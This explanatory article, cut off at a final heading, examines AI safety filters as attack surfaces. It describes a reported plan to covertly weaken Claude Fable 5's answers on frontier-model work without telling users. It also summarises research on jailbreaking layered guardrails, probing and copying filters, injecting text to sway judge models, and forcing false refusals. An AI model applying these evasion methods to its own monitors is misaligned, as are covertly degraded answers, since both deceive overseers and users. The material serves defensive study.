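# Safety filters and moderation rules as attack surfaces

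## What is a safety filter, and in what ways can it be attacked?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is any component of an AI system that blocks, alters or reroutes a request or an output under a safety rule. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add filters because a model that can debug a program can often help write malware too. Online platforms have filtered their users' posts for much longer, and the most familiar similar tool is the email spam filter.

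Filters make ordinary mistakes, but they also fail because people deliberately attack them. Security researchers use the term "attack surface" for the points where an adversary can influence a system or learn from it. A filter adds its own points because it reads text that strangers write, it reacts in ways they can observe, and its developers change it whenever someone reports a weakness. The question is how much these extra points reduce the protection a filter provides.

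### The path of one request

When a user asks an AI model to look for security holes in a piece of software, an input classifier scores the request before the model responds. A classifier is a model that sorts text or images into classes, here "allowed" and "not allowed". According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the checks cover memory, connected services, web search results and files as well as what the user types, so a passage in a downloaded document can trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause.

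If the request passes, it reaches a model whose developers have trained it to decline some kinds of work. A refusal is any response in which the model or its filter declines to carry out a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, while a refusal by a classifier carries a machine-readable stop code. Training can greatly increase how often the model itself refuses jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would still need to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

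An output classifier reads the reply while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an output classifier with an input classifier. The output classifier stops many universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

A model that acts as an agent, running commands and editing files for a user, needs rules about actions as well as words. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such rules for the company's coding agent. A fixed allowlist permits tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files. Edits inside the user's project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a judge model, a language model used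 as a filter, which reads a text and a written policy and gives a verdict. The default policy has more than twenty block rules, including rules against mass deletion of cloud storage and disabling logs. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a request flagged by a filter can pass to a fallback model, which is less capable than the main one. In its example, a request that Claude Fable 5 declines goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Whether this happens depends on the subject of the request. If a user asks Opus 5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, Opus 5 should answer. If the user asks it to scan compiled binaries, Opus 4.8 may answer instead. An attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked without a fallback.

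Not every product has all of these layers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that providers offer, distinguishes filters that run on the provider's servers from those that exist only if a customer builds them. OpenAI's toolkit for agents, for instance, provides a framework for checking inputs, outputs and tools, but the customer writes the rules. Two applications built on the same model can therefore have different defences.

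Layers help because an attacker has to beat all of them in the same attempt. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the model still produces harmful content. They measure both the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and the share that end in a harmful answer. If a filter missed 5% of attacks and the model failed to refuse 8.5%, only about 0.4% would get through, provided the two layers failed independently. But an attacker searches for inputs on which they fail together.

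### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and judge models

The simplest filter compares text with a stored list of words or patterns. Patterns work well for phone numbers and email addresses because these have a predictable form. Keyword lists are fast and need little computing power, and anyone can see why one flagged a text. Wang and colleagues observe that they do poorly on attacks that match no stored pattern, so a rephrased request may pass.

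A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and produces a score, so it can recognise a harmful request in wording that nobody listed. It needs training data and computing power, and its developers have to retrain it as attacks change. A judge model uses a language model to interpret meaning and can reason in writing before it decides. It costs more to run than either alternative. It can also explain its verdicts, which helps the people who maintain it, though Wang and colleagues warn that explanations may create another attack surface.

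Most production systems run such filters outside the main model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises this arrangement because an external filter cannot observe the model's internal activity. The paper's example is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a file. By the time a filter inspects the reply, the hidden instructions have already redirected the model. This objection is stronger against output filters than against filters that screen the email or file before the model reads it. Filters that monitor the model's internals also need access to them, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

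### Two kinds of error

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless item, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. For a classifier that gives scores, the balance between these errors depends on the threshold, the score above which it blocks an item. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones.

An invented example gives a sense of the quantities. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

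| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Total flags | 10,940 | 30,960 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 3.2% |

More than nine in ten of the requests that the looser setting flags are harmless, even though the setting sounds accurate. The stricter setting catches 40 more harmful requests but blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, about 500 for each additional harmful request it catches.

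Most flags are wrong because harmful requests are so rare. Flagging 1% of 999,000 harmless requests produces 9,990 wrongful flags, while catching 95% of 1,000 harmful requests produces only 950 correct ones. Even a filter that caught all 1,000 would be right only 9.1% of the time if it still flagged 1% of the harmless requests. Lowering the rate of wrongful flags helps more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical in which attacks are equally rare. A defence that catches 90% of them and passes 99.9% of harmless traffic is right in 47.4% of its interventions, far more often than either setting in the table, even though it catches a smaller share of attacks.

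Developers of deployed filters know this and often choose the threshold based on how many refusals they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for some of their test systems so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, they report a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system and a flag rate of 0.05% for its successor. On a million requests, that would be 3,800 refusals and 500 flags, correct and mistaken ones included, against 10,940 in the invented example. The comparison is loose because those filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmful requests are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand.

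Anthropic's coding agent shows the same trade-off, with measured error rates. Its judge model works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first has flagged. With both running, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% of harmless actions, but misses rose to 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% rests on only 52 recorded cases, so the true figure could be some way off, though the direction of the change is clear. Anthropic could tolerate the remaining wrongful blocks because the agent usually needs only one retry after each. Wrongly blocking a patient's medical question would be more serious.

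All of these rates apply to a given mix of traffic, so they are a poor guide to how the filter performs against someone who chooses inputs to trigger its mistakes.

### What an attacker may want

*The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on machine learning systems and applies the scheme to SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. According to a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, attacks on integrity in this scheme increase false negatives, attacks on availability increase false positives, and attacks on privacy extract confidential information from the classifier. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same three categories for attacks on AI systems in general. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's 2025 taxonomy adds categories for generative AI, including prompt injection and misuse. Applied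 to safety filters, this work suggests four aims an attacker might have.

An attacker may want to get past the filter, as jailbreakers do. Developers have defended mostly against this kind of attack. For it to succeed, every filter in the way must return a false negative, and the model's own training must also fail.

An attacker can also try to make the filter block something harmless. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) notes that earlier work on guard models concentrated on evasion, and studies attacks that make these models reject benign requests. The attacker need not be the user. If a classifier also reads files and search results, whoever wrote the file or web page could trigger it, and the person who loses service may never learn why. Such an attack would also be hard to notice. In the invented example, the looser filter already produces 9,990 false positives, so a few dozen deliberate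 ones would be hard to pick out.

An attacker may also probe a filter to learn where its boundary lies. Each verdict reveals a little, and some systems return more than a yes or no. A classifier refusal from Claude can name the policy area that triggered it, which helps an attacker map the filter as much as it helps an honest developer fix a prompt. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals concerning biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning, where the company measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals are exempt. The filter's error rate limits where a developer can use this defence, because each false positive could mean billing an honest customer for the filter's mistake.

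Finally, an attacker may try to influence the verdict from inside the text that the filter reads. Instead of disguising the harmful content, as in evasion, the attacker addresses the filter directly and gives it reasons, or orders, to approve. This doesn't work on keyword lists, but a judge model is a language model and can follow instructions in the text it is judging. To guard against this in Anthropic's coding agent, the system removes the agent's own explanations and all tool outputs from the session record before the judge model receives it, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands. The judge model then has less context, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for resistance to injected text.

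### Rules and patches as targets

On 25 April 2025 Omar Maarouf, a software entrepreneur and regular in jailbreaking competitions, gave a talk called *Role Reversal* at the security conference CanSecWest. In the abstract (CanSecWest, 2025), he argued that "the rules, filters, and patched protocols often become primary targets", and even that measures designed to counter known weaknesses had themselves become means of attack. He promised real examples from competitions and red-teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), but the abstract describes none, so his claims need evidence from elsewhere.

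The claim that safety filters are attack surfaces has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that attackers target filters, which is close to a truism, since anyone who wants forbidden help has to get past whatever forbids it. The strong reading is that a safety measure can supply the means of an attack that would not exist without it. A forced false positive fits the strong reading, because an attacker cannot trigger a filter on a service that has none. An ordinary jailbreak fits only the weak one, because it defeats the safeguard and leaves the service roughly where it would have been without it.

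A patch is a change made to a filter, rule or model in response to a reported weakness. It can leave the old weakness open, add a new one, or do both. For example, someone might report that a certain coded phrase gets a harmful request past a filter. If the developer adds the phrase to a keyword list, the reported attack stops working, but the filter is no better at recognising the same request in other words. If the developer instead lowers the classifier's threshold until it catches the phrase, more harmless text will also set off the filter, which gives anyone who wants to cause false positives more material to work with. A developer who tests a patch only by repeating the reported attack will see neither problem.

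A better test uses attacks that the developer has never seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test of the coding agent's judge model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the judge model, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, which a fix tailored to the reported attacks would have been unlikely to do. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12 attacks in 100, roughly the rate Anthropic gives for the two sets combined, the new one would catch six of those 12 but miss nearly two that the old one had caught.

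## What can an outsider learn about a filter by watching it?

People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot read its filter's rules, but they can send it text and see what comes back. The response often shows them more than whether the request got through.

The refusal message is the most obvious clue. A classifier refusal can name the policy area involved. Claude's apps also show the user which fallback model answered instead, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document for Claude Fable 5. Timing is another clue. If a refusal arrives before the model has written anything, the input classifier probably acted. If an answer breaks off partway, the output classifier probably did, and the user may already have seen the first part.

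A service can reveal which layer blocked a request even if it words all its refusals the same way. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4's interface directly showed which component had blocked a request. With GPT-5, an outsider could infer this over several queries from side channels, which are incidental clues such as response time. For instance, a request that the first layer stops can get a response sooner than one that passes through the whole system.

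### How much a yes or no is worth

Suppose a service removes all of these clues and returns only "allowed" or "blocked". One answer reveals very little, but an attacker can ask again. Imagine 1,000 versions of a text, arranged from plainly harmless to plainly forbidden, with a filter that starts blocking somewhere along the line. Testing the middle version rules out half of the possible starting points, and testing the middle of what remains rules out half of those left. Ten tests are enough to find exactly where blocking starts, and twenty would be enough for a million versions.

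Real texts don't line up as neatly as those in the invented example. A filter responds to thousands of features at once, so mapping even part of its boundary takes far more than twenty questions. The example still shows why the number of queries matters and why some queries reveal more than others. An answer gives the attacker a full bit of information only when both outcomes seem equally likely. If the attacker is 99% sure that the filter will allow a text, the answer gives about 0.08 bits on average. Efficient probing therefore concentrates on borderline cases. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack from 2026, needs only the filter's allow-or-block verdicts.

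### Copying a guardrail for $85

Someone who collected enough verdicts might train a copy of the filter and study it in private. In November 2025, Yao, Xia and colleagues tried this on three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. Like ordinary customers, they could only send text and read the replies. They started with a small Llama model that Meta lets anyone download and trained it on several thousand jailbreak and prompt-injection attempts. The reward was the commercial system's score of the copy's answers, and they added training examples where the copy and the original disagreed most.

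The researchers report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and a cost of less than $85. The cost is for the run against ChatGPT and covers only query fees, since they trained the copy on their own machines. Even so, almost anyone with the skills to run the experiment could afford it.

The 0.92 measures how closely the copy's answers matched the original's on single-choice questions about values, which covered nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It is not the share of the vendor's rules that the copy recovered, which the researchers could not have checked because they had never seen the rules. Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with copying, since Meta had already trained the Llama model to behave as a helpful assistant, and it would presumably give the conventional answer to many ethical questions anyway. Without Llama's score before it was trained to copy the original, the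 rate cannot show how much the copy learned.

Yao and colleagues also measured safety more directly, using separate moderation models to score the answers for toxicity, with lower scores meaning safer answers. On jailbreak attempts, ChatGPT scored 0.025 on one of these models and its copy scored 0.201, about eight times as high. The copies of DeepSeek and Qwen3 also scored far worse than the originals. On prompt injections the copies came closer to the originals, and a GPT-4o judge rated the copy of ChatGPT slightly safer than ChatGPT. So the copy had learned something about refusing, but it remained much laxer than the original on jailbreaks.

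It is also unclear what the researchers copied. They asked the chatbot to grade proposed answers for safety and trained the copy on those grades, which may not match what the vendor's filter blocks. An outsider who sees only the final reply can't separate the filter's effect from that of the model's own training, so a copy trained on such replies mixes the two.

An outsider can build a copy that matches a filter's verdicts without learning the filter's rules. Suppose the original blocks instructions for poisoning someone, while the copy blocks any mention of a poison. If every test question that names a poison also asks how to use it on someone, the two will give the same verdicts throughout the test. But if a parent asks whether a household cleaner is dangerous, the copy will block the question and the original will allow it.

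An attacker might not care about this difference. With a copy that gave the right verdicts on their own requests, they could rehearse without limit and without the vendor noticing. Yao and colleagues plausibly suggest that a copy would make later jailbreaks easier, but their experiments measure how good the copy is, not how well an attack prepared on it works against the original. The copy of ChatGPT was lax on jailbreaks, so getting past it would be weak evidence of getting past ChatGPT.

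### Beating the layers one at a time

McKenzie and colleagues measured attacks on a layered defence they built from public models. The team came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation; the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body; and the University of Oxford. In the version that resisted attacks best, Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, classified both inputs and outputs using written instructions and a few examples, while a larger model, Qwen3-14B, answered the questions. The researchers set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests. That is far more than most commercial services could accept, so the test favoured the defence.

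Conventional attacks on the defence succeeded on 0% of the requests in ClearHarm, a collection of requests with no innocent purpose, but these attacks were not designed for a system with several layers. The researchers then built an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, which dealt with the layers in stages. The attacker could not look inside any component but could tell which one had stopped a failed attempt. This attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, counting only answers to which a grading model gave its highest harm rating.

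The attack took 507 hours of computing on H100 chips, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The 71% comes from the best of four final versions of the attack, and a request counted as a success if any of 40 rephrasings worked. An attacker can do the same, so the figure is a fair measure of the danger, but it overstates the chance that a single attempt gets through.

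Attackers need far fewer tries if they can see which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose there are three independent layers, and a blind guess gets past each of them once in 1,000 tries. An attacker who can see which layer acted can work on the first until something passes, keep that, and move on to the next. This takes about 1,000 tries per layer, or 3,000 in all. If the attacker sees only that the whole attempt failed, a guess must get past all three layers at once, which happens once in a billion tries.

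| What the attacker sees | Kind of layers | Average number of tries | Time at ten tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which layer blocked | Independent | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| Only that something blocked | Independent | 1,000,000,000 | About 3 years |
| Only that something blocked | With shared weaknesses | 4,000 | About 7 minutes |

The same thing would happen with a combination lock that clicked whenever one of its dials was right. The last row shows what happens when the layers are not independent. If half of the inputs that beat the first layer also beat the second, and half of those beat the third, one guess in 4,000 succeeds, and hiding which layer blocked an input barely helps the defender. A developer who builds both classifiers from the same model, as McKenzie and colleagues did, should expect some overlap.

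The figure of a billion also depends on the attacker guessing blindly, but an attacker can practise on another system first. In a second experiment, the researchers developed an attack on a stand-in system they controlled, then used it on the original target. The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests and took only 15 hours of computing. The stand-in used a different model with simpler instructions, so it was not a close copy of the target.

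McKenzie and colleagues present this as early evidence that an attack can work even if it is designed without any access to the target. This slightly overstates the result because, to save time, they picked their best candidates by testing them on the target's separate components, which an outsider could not have done. They argue that an attacker could instead test candidates on the whole system, though this would take more queries. They also expect this particular attack to fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it.

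It is less certain how far the result applies to commercial systems. The researchers say that attacks on individual components exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both leading models in 2025, but they measured the 71% on a system they built themselves from small public models. Their main advice is that a refusal should look the same and take the same time whichever layer produces it, and this applies either way.

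### Hidden lists and easy guesses

Sometimes an outsider doesn't have to send any queries, because the developer has shipped the filter with the product in disguised form. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, came with a list of 1,170 forbidden words stored as hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from text. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list in 2021. According to NYU's *Banned*, it held offensive terms along with words such as "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users.

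Anyone who has a list of hashed words can recover words from it by hashing every word in a dictionary and looking for matches. This works because the same word always produces the same hash, even though a good hash function is practically impossible to run backwards. An ordinary computer can hash 200,000 words in about a second. If the developer chose a function so slow that each word took a full second, the search would still finish in under two and a half days. Mixing a secret value into each hash would not help either, because a program that checks words on the user's computer needs that value to compute the hashes.

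Hashing protects long random passwords because there are too many possibilities to try, but it does little to hide a list of offensive words, which has few likely entries. The developer could keep the list on a server so that nobody can download it, but an outsider could still recover it by submitting dictionary words one by one and watching for refusals. That is slower, and the company may notice.

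Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found a similar disguise in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its filter converted each finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content, and compared it with the stored embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. If the picture was too similar to any of them, the user saw a black image. The filter became stricter when a picture came close to any of three further concepts. The developers had published the code and the embeddings but not the words the embeddings represented.

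The researchers computed embeddings for a long list of candidate words and compared the results. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three additional concepts represented children. None of the concepts covered violence or gore, so the filter let through violent pictures, including violent pictures of children.

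The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The motive is reasonable, but the secrecy did little to stop attackers, since the general bypass that Rando and colleagues found required no knowledge of the blocked concepts. It mostly harmed people such as someone building a children's app on Stable Diffusion, who could not know without the list that they had to add their own violence filter.

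### How much should a developer keep secret?

Rando and colleagues argue for openness on the principle, accepted by cryptographers since the nineteenth century, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They want developers to document their filters, publish known weaknesses and provide a contact for people who find new ones. They also point out that users cannot tell a secret safety filter from a censor. For example, nobody could ask why "Palestine" was on Copilot's list until someone had decoded the list.

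The principle suits ciphers better than filters. A cipher's secrecy depends on a key, which its owner can quickly replace if it is stolen. A filter has no such key, so the developer must retrain it to change its behaviour. Anyone who obtains a trained classifier can also test as many inputs on it as they like without being observed. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies not to release their safeguard models or closely related models, and to control access tightly.

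These two sets of advice mostly concern different things. A statement that a filter covers nudity but not violence is very useful to an honest developer, and an attacker could learn most of it from a few queries. The classifier itself is mainly useful to the attacker. It is harder to say what a company should do about weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed, because publishing them helps both groups.

Stable Diffusion showed its users every block but concealed what the filter checked for. In June 2026 Anthropic did roughly the reverse. In the original system card for Claude Fable 5, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted at length, Anthropic said the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. It gave examples, such as building training infrastructure, and named the methods, including altering the user's prompt and adjusting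 the model's internal activity. But users would not see when this happened, and no fallback model would take over. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Complaints began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and never find out. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy so that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8 and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal.

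Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Making the limits visible does not address that objection. Other critics objected mainly to the concealment. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, but treats hiding the restriction as a serious mistake.

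Anthropic had a reasonable argument for hiding the limits. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives. A rival who can see each block can reword the request until it gets through. The developer then has to widen the filter to catch the rewordings, which also blocks more harmless requests. If the rival never learns that a filter has acted, they have less reason to reword anything.

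A spokesperson warned that the change might cause more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, and the revised system card says that Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage and would improve precision later. The filter may therefore now visibly block some honest researchers' work that the hidden version would have left alone.

A visible block still seems better for researchers than a hidden limit. A researcher who sees a block can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, whereas one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may blame their own idea or publish a wrong measurement of Fable's ability. Hidden limits would also have hurt Anthropic. It estimated that they would have affected 300 requests in every million, and users could not have reported mistakes they couldn't notice. Anthropic could have claimed very few false positives, but no outsider could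 have checked that claim.

Concealment would also have given less protection than it seems to. Anthropic had announced the practice in a public document, so a well-funded rival would have known to test Fable on problems with known answers. Such testing is slower and less certain than reading a refusal, so concealment might have delayed a rival for a while, but the rivals that worry Anthropic most presumably have the resources to do it.

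The uniform refusals that McKenzie and colleagues recommend conceal much less. The user still learns that the system declined the request, but not which layer declined it. Hiding the layer still has a drawback, because customers' software uses the machine-readable code on a classifier refusal to decide when to call a fallback model. Anthropic could hide the layer without breaking that software by attaching the same code when the model itself declines.

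## How can a filter be made to block harmless requests?

An attacker who knows what a filter blocks can get another person's harmless request blocked by adding something to it that triggers the filter. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, because the victim loses a service they were entitled to use. The server still works normally, unlike in the more familiar kind of denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic until it can't cope.

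The attacker needs a way to add material to the victim's request. The victim may fetch it unknowingly, for example when an AI agent reads a web page. Tampered software can add it to every prompt, and in a shared chat another participant can type it. The attacker also has to know what triggers the filter. The developer may have published this. Otherwise, finding out may take a long search and a copy of the filter's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

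On platforms that act on users' complaints, an attacker may be able to get a harmless post blocked without altering it. If a platform automatically hid any post that drew 50 complaints, 50 people could get one hidden by reporting it together.

### Why strictness can help the attacker

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score above 80. If a harmless question about cooking scores 10, an attacker has to add something that raises the score by more than 70 points to get it blocked. If the developer lowers the threshold to 50 to catch more jailbreaks, a rise of just over 40 points is enough, and every other harmless request is also closer to being blocked.

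Adding layers to a filter can also make it easier to get harmless requests blocked, because an attacker who wants a refusal needs to trigger only one layer, while a jailbreaker has to get past all of them. Suppose a filter has three independent layers, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each one, whether into passing a harmful request or blocking a harmless one. In 1,000 attempts, a jailbreaker would succeed about once, while someone trying to cause a refusal would succeed about 271 times.

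### Thirty characters of text

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), first released in 2024, describes forced refusals as a danger that research on language models had overlooked. It was an early paper on the problem, but Barreno's group had described attacks on the availability of spam filters years before, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* cites a July 2024 paper by Shao, Liu and colleagues on making models that read images refuse safe prompts.

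In the main experiment, the attacker has the filter's weights, which anyone can get for Llama Guard, a family of filters that Meta publishes. On the victim's computer, the attacker can also change the prompt template, the fixed text an application adds to whatever the user types. A flaw in the application might allow this, or the attacker might trick the user into installing an altered template. Once the template is changed, the filter blocks nearly all of the user's ordinary questions.

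An automated search found short strings that triggered the filter but meant little to a human reader. Adding about 30 characters of English words to harmless prompts caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of them, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Banning a list of toxic words from the added text did not change the success rate, but the strings grew to about 49 characters. Short prompts were easier to block than long ones, perhaps because the added text made up more of the filter's input.

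The researchers ran the same attack on three generations of Llama Guard, varying where they placed the added text. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each version blocked.

| Position of the added text | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 68.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Random position | 53.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |

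Each new version was easier to trigger than the last, wherever the text was placed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers of such filters pay too little attention to forced false positives. Greater strictness could explain this pattern, but so could the different underlying models on which Meta built the three versions. A better test of strictness would run the attack on one filter at several thresholds.

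The attack was weaker when the attacker had less access. An attacker who could only send queries and read the replies still got 85.1% of harmless prompts blocked on Llama Guard 3 by adding text at the end, but only 52.7% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on its successor GPT-4o. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 got 65.8% of prompts blocked on Llama Guard 2 and 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons step by step. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o, unlike later reasoning models, doesn't work through a problem at length before answering. Llama Guard is also a separate filter, while GPT-4o is a chatbot that declines requests itself, and that difference may explain more.

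The researchers also tried corrupting the model itself. Companies often adapt a model by training it further on their own examples, so an attacker who supplies some of those examples can teach it to refuse. After training on 20 examples, half of them poisoned, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless prompts that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. The paper's introduction gives this figure for "ChatGPT", but GPT-4o refused only 12.5% after the same training.

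Two defences borrowed from work on jailbreaks did more harm than good. One randomly alters the input before it reaches the filter, and the other adds a protective prompt. Both made the attack less successful, but with them the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary precautions against phishing and software flaws, and a manual check of the whole system if refusals suddenly rise.

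An attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer could break the application instead, but the researchers argue that refusals are less conspicuous than a crash. That is plausible, because a user who gets repeated refusals would probably blame an overcautious filter before suspecting an intruder.

### Photographs that look unsafe to a filter

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes an attack that needs no access to the victim's computer. The attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary pictures, such as landscapes or photographs of pets, and posts them on an image-sharing site. When someone downloads one and asks an AI service to edit or describe it, the service's guard model rejects the request. The attacker can't know what the victim will ask, so the altered picture has to trigger the filter whatever the request is.

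The researchers had the weights of all four guard models they attacked. They drew up to 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections and paired each photograph with ten realistic requests that they had not used to prepare the attack. When each colour value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the guards flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered pictures, depending on the guard and the collection, and almost none of the originals. The 84% in the paper's abstract is the result for one guard on one collection.

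An attacker could also choose which violation the filter reports. The researchers targeted a particular category and got Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's image filter, to label 79.8% of harmless images as sex-related crimes. If a service suspends accounts over such labels, the victim could lose their account as well as the answer to one request.

Simple image processing gave only partial protection. With a smaller limit on the changes to the images, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against Llama Guard 3 Vision. JPEG compression reduced this to 71.2%. Smoothing the images was the most effective of the three methods tried, reducing it to 61.4%.

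But pictures made for one guard fooled the others at most 3.7% of the time. The researchers present this as useful to a company that wants to disrupt a rival without setting off its own filter. It also helps defenders, because the attack achieves little without the target guard's weights. A service could have a second, different guard check each flagged picture and refuse only if both agreed. This would stop most of these false alarms, but a truly harmful picture would then get through if it fooled either guard.

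### Robots that stop for a recording

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes an attack that requires neither access to the model's weights nor computing power. In some robots, a language model chooses actions based on a camera image, the current task, and a transcript of speech picked up by a microphone. If a person shouts that something is wrong, the robot should stop. An attacker could hide a $5 Bluetooth speaker nearby and play the same words when there is no danger, and the model would receive the same transcript as it would for a real warning.

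Steinberg and Gal tested this in simulation. For each decision, a model received a generated picture of a household scene, the transcript and a task, such as bringing someone a walker, and chose one of 25 actions. They tested four models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese laboratory OpenGVLab. In the test with the six most effective phrases, one warning stopped the robot in 38.3% to 74.2% of trials, depending on the model, and three different warnings stopped it in 79.2% to 98.3%.

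Repeating one warning three times was much less effective, and for three of the four models it worked less well than playing it once. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. That is sensible when a smoke detector and a worried person both raise the alarm, but here all the warnings came from one attacker. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis, although the models' written reasoning often combined the warnings this way.

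These figures come from the phrases that worked best. Individual phrases stopped the robot between 1.7% and 33.9% of the time, averaged over every model and defence. Warnings that the model could check against the picture, such as a spill on the floor, seldom worked. Warnings of a fault inside the motor, which no camera could see, worked more often.

The researchers then tried to protect the robot by changing its written instructions. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7% for the five most effective phrases. But with that instruction, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, so the robot was hardly safer.

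Some robots also lost time without stopping. Under the same instruction, Alibaba's model halted in only 10% of attack trials, but in 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of getting on with its task. It often did this without an attack as well, so Steinberg and Gal subtract the disruption rate in trials without an attack and attribute the remaining 31.5 percentage points to the injected warnings.

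The attack also stopped a version of Alibaba's model whose safety training had been removed. Averaged over all conditions, it succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% against the original. For this model at least, the weakness seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions, so removing the safeguards would not fix it.

Steinberg and Gal recommend checking who is speaking before the words reach the language model, or handling emergency stops in a separate system. They tested neither measure and ran no trials on physical robots. They acknowledge that someone close enough to hide a loudspeaker could unplug the robot or stand in its way. The attack would be more worrying if someone broke into an online transcription service that supplied a whole fleet of robots.

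### Anthropic's test string

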